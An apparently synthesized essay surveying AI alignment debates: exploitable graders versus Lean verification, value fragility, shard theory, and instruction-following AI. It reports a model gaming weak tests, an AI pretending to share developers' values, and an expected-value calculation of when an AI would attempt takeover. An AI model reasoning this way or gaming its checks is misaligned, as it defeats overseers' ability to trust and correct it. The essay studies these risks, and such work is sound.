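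Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important, or whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Suppose a problem is about all whole numbers greater than 2, but the person who translates it into Lean accidentally restricts it to even ones. A system could then prove the easier statement and pass the check. People still have to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

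The release contains only successes that OpenAI chose to publish, so we can't tell from it how often the model tried to get around a problem instead of solving it. Proving a theorem is also easier to contain than developing a paint, because the product is text and the work doesn't have to involve chambers, bookings or colleagues. So these results don't refute Barnett and Gillen, who are concerned with long projects in the world, but they make it hard to maintain that difficulty and novelty alone lead to bad results.

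### Difficulty or the quality of the grader?

A system can exploit its grader even on easy tasks. The Python problems in the MONA experiment were elementary, but the model still learned to write useless tests because nobody rewarded thorough ones. The mathematics was far harder, yet the proofs that passed Lean are almost certainly valid. The two cases suggest that a weak grader is a more basic cause of exploitation than a hard task.

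A weak grader is still more dangerous on harder tasks. Suppose a system tries one independent approach after another and submits the first that passes. Each approach has probability h of being a real solution and probability c of being a fake that the grader accepts. The system then submits a fake with probability c/(h + c).

| Chance that an approach really works | Chance of a fake if c is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a fake if c is 1 in 100,000 |
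|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 9% |

In this model, the risk depends only on the ratio of c to h. A task that is a hundred times harder needs a grader that accepts a hundred times fewer fakes to keep the risk the same. The model leaves out the system's motives, which also affect the risk by changing c. With the same grader, c would be smaller if the system's values steered it away from fakes and larger if training had rewarded it for finding exploits.

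Researchers could measure these effects separately by giving a model mathematical problems of varying difficulty, some checked by Lean and others by a less reliable judge. They would need to record failed attempts to exploit the judge as well as successful ones, because counting only the successes would not show how often the model tried.

Even a perfect grader of results would not judge how the system obtained them. A proof is still valid even if the system broke into a server to get the computing power to find it. To rule that out, developers would have to supervise the system's actions, restrict its access or train it on approval of each step.

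Most hard tasks also lack a checker like Lean. A salt-spray chamber only roughly predicts corrosion over fifty years on a bridge, and a trial of a cancer drug can take years and still miss a rare side effect. Barnett and Gillen count AI alignment research among the hard tasks. Lean could check the theorems in such research, but nobody yet knows how to state in Lean that a system will still follow instructions when it is much more capable.

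## Are slightly wrong values disastrous if nothing maximizes them?

Slightly wrong values can be disastrous even if nothing maximizes them, depending on what "slightly" means and how much power the agent has. An agent whose values are close to people's in every situation it could bring about would do little damage even if it maximized. An agent whose values agree with people's only in everyday situations is safe as long as it stays near those situations. An agent that wants something completely different could ruin the future with only mild optimization.

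### What "slightly wrong" could mean

In informal notes from 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined value fragility as the claim that, for any two agents with slightly different values, a future optimized very hard for one agent's values will be nearly worthless to the other. He pointed out that this isn't true of every pair. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be happy in a universe run by a paperclip maximizer, though the maximizer would hate a universe run by that agent. Somebody who mainly wants to prevent suffering could accept a universe of staples or rocks.

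Whether value is fragile depends on where the two sets of values agree. Suppose that V is the true value of a future, U is the value an AI assigns to it, and the two never differ by more than ε for any possible future. Let a be the future the AI likes best and b the one that is truly best. Then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

If futures score between 0 and 100 and the agent's score for each one is off by at most one point (ε = 1), a maximizer loses at most two points, however widely it searches. Fragility therefore requires values that agree with the right ones in familiar cases but differ from them a lot in some others.

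Carlsmith reconstructs the argument for fragility as a case of extremal Goodhart. If the search is wide enough, scoring highest on the wrong values is no evidence that an outcome is truly valuable, so the outcome should be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. He does not consider the argument airtight, because nobody has explained in enough detail when slightly wrong values stop tracking the right ones.

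Fragility is also a separate question from whether similar people would reach the same values if they thought for long enough. Two sisters who start with different opinions about happiness might end up agreeing, or they might keep disagreeing and still love each other's ideal worlds. Each has reason to dread a future designed by the other only if their values still differ after reflection and strong optimization magnifies the difference. Carlsmith guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often converge, and he would not be surprised to like the ideal futures of many other people.

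The argument for fragility also applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept experience machines or endless repetition of the same bliss, which *Value is Fragile* treats as disasters. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness and the least suffering, agree on many practical questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it. Taken far enough, the argument would lead a person to distrust everyone else, and even their own future self after a book had slightly changed their mind. Anyone who finds this absurd must believe that some differences in values are tolerable, which leaves the question of how large they can be.

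### Values learned like faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that the errors AI systems make when they learn values may be too small to be disastrous. People's values already differ, so putting an AI with values in the human range in charge would be no worse, on average, than putting other people in charge. She also objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a value, such as boredom, completely. She compares values to human faces, which are fragile in the same sense because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child who draws a face from memory might forget the nose, much as a programmer who lists human values from memory might forget boredom, but a network trained on many photographs rarely makes this kind of mistake. Nearly all the computer-generated faces she looked at were ordinary.

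Giving a value slightly too little weight can be far less harmful than leaving it out. In the earlier example, twelve units of a resource are divided among three equally important goods. Suppose an agent divides the units in the way it considers best, using standards that have the right form but put the wrong weight on the third good.

| Agent's weight on the third good | True total with square roots | True total with logarithms |
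|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 6.00 | 4.16 |
| 0.8 | 5.97 | 4.14 |
| 0.5 | 5.77 | 4.01 |
| 0.1 | 5.13 | 2.93 |
| 0 | 4.90 | Falls without limit |

Setting the third good's weight 20% too low reduces the value achieved by about half a percent, even though the agent maximizes. The agent protects the third good because it takes into account that each unit of a good matters more when the good is scarce. An agent that ignored diminishing returns would count each unit of the third good as 0.8 and each unit of the others as 1. The same small error would then be ruinous, because the agent would give the third good nothing.

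The faces did not reassure Soares, who said he would pay attention when the image a network rates as most face-like looked human. Images optimized for a classifier's score often look bizarre. Another commenter replied that face generators don't optimize images this way. They learn what faces are usually like and produce new examples, and when the commenter asked one for its most typical face, the result looked normal.

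These replies fit different kinds of agents. A planner that chooses the future with the highest score is like a search for the most face-like image. A quantilizer, or an agent that mostly does what its training made typical, is closer to the generator, so Grace's comparison is better evidence about non-maximizing agents than about maximizers. But typical behaviour isn't always enough. One participant compared planning to writing a really good essay, which takes more than being able to write ordinary ones.

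People also judge faces better than plans. They notice a misplaced eye at once, but they might approve a plan whose harm appears decades later, and a network trained on their judgements would learn to approve it too. A system can also understand what people value without caring about it. Grace accepts that training might produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' values, and its real values could then be almost anything.

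### Paperclips and distorted helpfulness

Carlsmith asked whether fragility requires extreme optimization. It hardly does in the case of paperclips, because an AI that pursued them only moderately would still create very little that people value, just as people who pursue their own goals produce few paperclips. But a paperclip goal is very different from human values, so the example is a poor guide to values that are only slightly wrong.

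His contrasting example is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly distorted ideas of all three. Suppose it gives a little too much weight to saving people time. When planning a wedding, it might book a caterer without offering the couple a choice, and they would probably still be pleased. But if it ran a country, it might replace elections with predictions of how everyone would vote, which would save millions of trips to polling stations but take away people's control over their government.

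Carlsmith thinks some extremity is usually necessary before such similar values lead to very different results, but he leaves open how much. In the election example, they do so once the AI applies its idea of helpfulness to a much larger decision than the ones it learned from, even if it doesn't search through millions of options or aim for the highest possible score. Limiting how hard an agent optimizes is therefore not enough if people also give it decisions very unlike those in its training.

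### Values that need few resources

The familiar paperclip maximizer has a single value, always wants more of the same thing, and cares as much about the distant future as about tomorrow. Carlsmith treats these as separate assumptions. A real AI might differ in any of these ways and still be unsafe. An AI that valued variety might fill the universe with the digits of pi, which never repeat, and people would find this as pointless as paperclips.

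How much an AI wants matters more directly. Suppose it gets 99% of the value it could have from a small amount of resources, and only the last 1% from controlling whole galaxies. If people let it have the small amount, it values life under human control at 0.99, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. A takeover is then worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 99%. If the AI instead always wants more, and values a future run by people at 0.05, any chance above 5% is enough.

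Fragility can therefore make conflict more likely and its outcome worse. People and the AI would each dislike what the other did with the galaxies. The calculation ignores any objection the AI has to the means of taking over, and such an objection could make it refuse even with good odds. The calculation is also little reassurance if a takeover is certain to succeed, because the last 1% may then be enough reason for the AI to take over.

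*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that unintended motivations may well be easy to satisfy. If an AI wants a high score from a grader, for example, its developers can give it one using almost no resources. The essay suggests satisfying such preferences as long as the AI remains useful and nobody has caught it behaving dangerously.

An agent with many values may have both modest and unlimited ones. Suppose an AI has ten values, of which nine can be satisfied with one planet each and the tenth is a desire for as many paperclips as possible. Once the AI has satisfied the nine, its only use for any other planet is to make paperclips. The nine would stop it from taking those planets only if one of them set a limit, such as respect for other people's property.

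Carlsmith suggests that it could help if an AI were a little nice, meaning that it cared to some extent about how things go by other people's standards. If people could live well on a thousandth of a very large future, an AI that gave them that much would leave them content. But if people also always valued having more, they would still lose almost everything they hoped for.

Having many AI systems with different values would not necessarily help. Carlsmith imagines a paperclip maximizer, a staple maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer dividing the universe among themselves, which is no better for people than leaving it to any one of them. One reader replied that billions of people today don't share a selfish person's goals and could easily take everything that person owns. Laws, moral norms and respect usually prevent this. That is a fair reason for hope, but these protections work because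 enough powerful people support them. Developers can't assume that AI systems much more capable than people would support them too.

### Turner's concession

In a discussion of shard theory, Turner considered two reasons an AI might have to care "in exactly the right way". He rejected the first, that its values must withstand a search for plans that exploit them. But he found it plausible that people's fate is very sensitive to how an AI's human-friendly values influence its decisions. If so, training might have to get many "niceness parameters" right, which he said might be very hard.

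For instance, an AI might care about people when it talks to them but not when it designs a power station, and protecting it from self-deception would not change that.

Turner still expected many values to be safer than one. He argued that it is easier to align part of an AI's motivations perfectly than to align everything it optimizes for, and that if more values influence the AI's decisions, it is more likely that some of them are aligned. A critic asked how conflicts between the values would be resolved, what would correct a distorted value before the AI's values became fixed, and why it would not be a catastrophe if the AI spent most of the future's resources on values that people do not share. Turner called these great points and did not claim to have a complete answer.

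### Training an AI to want diamonds

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how developers might train an AI to value diamonds. They would give it increasingly difficult tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, and reward it for finishing one and reaching a diamond. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares objects that tasks hard enough to make the AI intelligent would also teach it other goals, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Along with its desire for diamonds, the AI might also develop similar desires, such as a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain style or for being near diamonds.

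Soares also argues that nobody can predict which of these goals would survive once the AI thought about them. Many people could not kill 100,000 others one by one but might be able to drop a nuclear bomb. If they noticed the inconsistency, they might decide to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones. The strongest feeling doesn't always win either. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking their opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it may end up deciding that the unease is right. One commenter suspected that an AI's desires for knowledge or power would be the most likely to survive, because they would be the most closely involved in its planning.

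Turner replied that he did not mind if the AI had other values. He argued that if it chose mainly by how many diamonds would result, it would reject any change to its values that led to fewer. He agreed that near misses were one of his main worries, but he thought fairly simple changes to the training might prevent them. He also said he was not trying to build a diamond maximizer, and he expected the AI to divide the future's resources among its values.

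Soares thinks the problem changes when an AI divides its resources among several goals. Researchers at MIRI had asked how to build an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, because they would learn from a solution how to aim any powerful system. An AI that made a decent amount of diamond while spending heavily on other goals would be progress, but it would not meet that standard. Accepting such an AI is reasonable if the goal is diamonds, since a tenth of a galaxy could supply an enormous number of them. It is riskier if the goal is human welfare, because the AI could use the other nine tenths in ways that harm people.

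A later commenter distinguished the claim that a superintelligence would waste most of the future from the claim that it would not care about people at all. The commenter attributed the second claim to MIRI and found little evidence for it, even though people's values differ from what evolution selected for. If training usually leaves some concern for people, a superintelligence could use the galaxies poorly without ending humanity.

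### Choices that developers have to get right

Steiner's *Shard theory alignment requires magic* makes a more practical criticism. He uses "magic" to mean steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out, such as choosing the training tasks and rewards. If a beginner plays chess only against a very strong program, and a teacher rewards every captured piece, the beginner will learn to capture pieces rather than to win. Tasks that are too simple may also fail, because the AI can do them without learning anything about people.

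Timing is also difficult. Steiner expects an AI to protect its values once it can reflect on them. If it starts too early, it may lock in crude goals, but if it starts too late, it may already have learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. He sees no way at present to recognize the right moment or control when it comes.

Turner answered that alignment might still be easy, because AI systems might readily pick up many values, including care for people. This could be true before anyone had good evidence for it. Steiner replied that robustness depends on the choices developers face. If each of ten independent choices has a 90% chance of being good enough, there is about a 35% chance that they all are. If each has a 99% chance, the chance that they all are rises to about 90%. Both thought researchers could start in simpler settings, such as video games, by studying how different training tasks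 affect what AI systems learn.

A supporter of shard theory thought Steiner's standard was too high. If the aim is only to stop AI systems from killing everyone, almost any friendly values might be enough, and developers could improve the details later. Steiner was not convinced that individual values would generalize as intended if their combination might not. The supporter's argument also depends on people still being able to make those improvements.

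### Following instructions without perfect values

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is mainly about large differences in values. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), current methods produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. On this account, such an AI most wants a world that people would find basically worthless, and a superintelligence could take control and create it. The argument could succeed even if small errors were harmless, because the errors it predicts are large.

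Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, sees a more general worry behind the book, that an AI's values must be exactly right. He agrees about an AI that optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals. He accepts that if those goals were even slightly wrong, the result would be roughly worthless, and that current methods are not precise enough to prevent this.

But he denies that developers need such an AI. He contrasts a "sovereign" AI, which people would have to trust to run the future without correction, with one that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power. The second kind can refuse because of a rule or habit about actions, without wanting the same distant future as people do. Its reasons could even be alien, as long as it refuses in every dangerous situation it meets. Similarly, an image classifier can sort ordinary photographs of cats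 well enough even if it is fooled by some pictures that would not fool a person.

The comparison with cats makes the task look easier than it is, because one mislabelled photograph does little harm. If an AI had a 99.99% chance of refusing each opportunity to seize power, and had 10,000 independent opportunities, the chance that it would accept at least one is 63%. Other safeguards might then stop it, but the acceptable error rate is still far lower than for photographs.

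Carlsmith is optimistic partly because current systems are trained on an enormous amount of human writing early on, so they have concepts of honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape their motives. He also notes that the misbehaviour people had seen by late 2025 mostly served understandable goals, such as finishing a task. Having such goals makes an AI less alien but not necessarily harmless, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face also seem to have had an understandable goal.

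He acknowledges other difficulties. An AI with some long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its rules do not quite forbid, or pretend to have good motives during training. Its refusals also have to hold the first time it has a real chance to take control. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives in systems smarter than people, and would do so only long enough to develop something better.

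### A wonderful future that loses most of its value

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that small moral errors could lose much of the future's potential value even if no AI takes over. It defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half of that value.

"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are happy and free, nature has recovered, war has ended and animals suffer very little. Such a world could still be making a serious mistake that few of its inhabitants notice, such as treating conscious digital minds as property or holding the wrong theory of what makes a life go well. Today, better health helps people whether wellbeing consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or goods such as friendship and knowledge. But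 a civilization that could design new kinds of minds might produce endless pleasure without friendship, or the reverse, and one of these choices could lose nearly all the value the civilization could have created.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as a product of many factors. A future that scored 90% on each of seven factors would achieve only 48% of the best possible value, just short of being mostly great. On their definition of value, a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than this future for certain. They admit that this conclusion isn't intuitive.

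"Slightly wrong" here means one or a few mistakes in a world that may be wonderful in absolute terms. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* says that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren, since even our own world without any of its suffering might achieve only a tiny fraction of that value. *Value is Fragile*, by contrast, predicts that almost nothing of worth would remain.

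On some moral views, an agent that does not maximize could cause most of this loss by doing too little. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a galaxy of flourishing lives might be billions of times more valuable than a civilization confined to one solar system. If so, an AI that kept humanity safe and happy near Earth but never let it expand would prevent almost all the value people could have created. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a society would reach a near-best future only by deliberately aiming for it.

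However, a narrow target can still be a likely outcome. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet powered flight is common because engineers aimed for it. People could likewise improve on a modest future if they remained free to revise its goals. An AI that restrained itself and accepted correction would leave them free to do so, but an AI that made its own plan permanent would not, even if the plan were modest.
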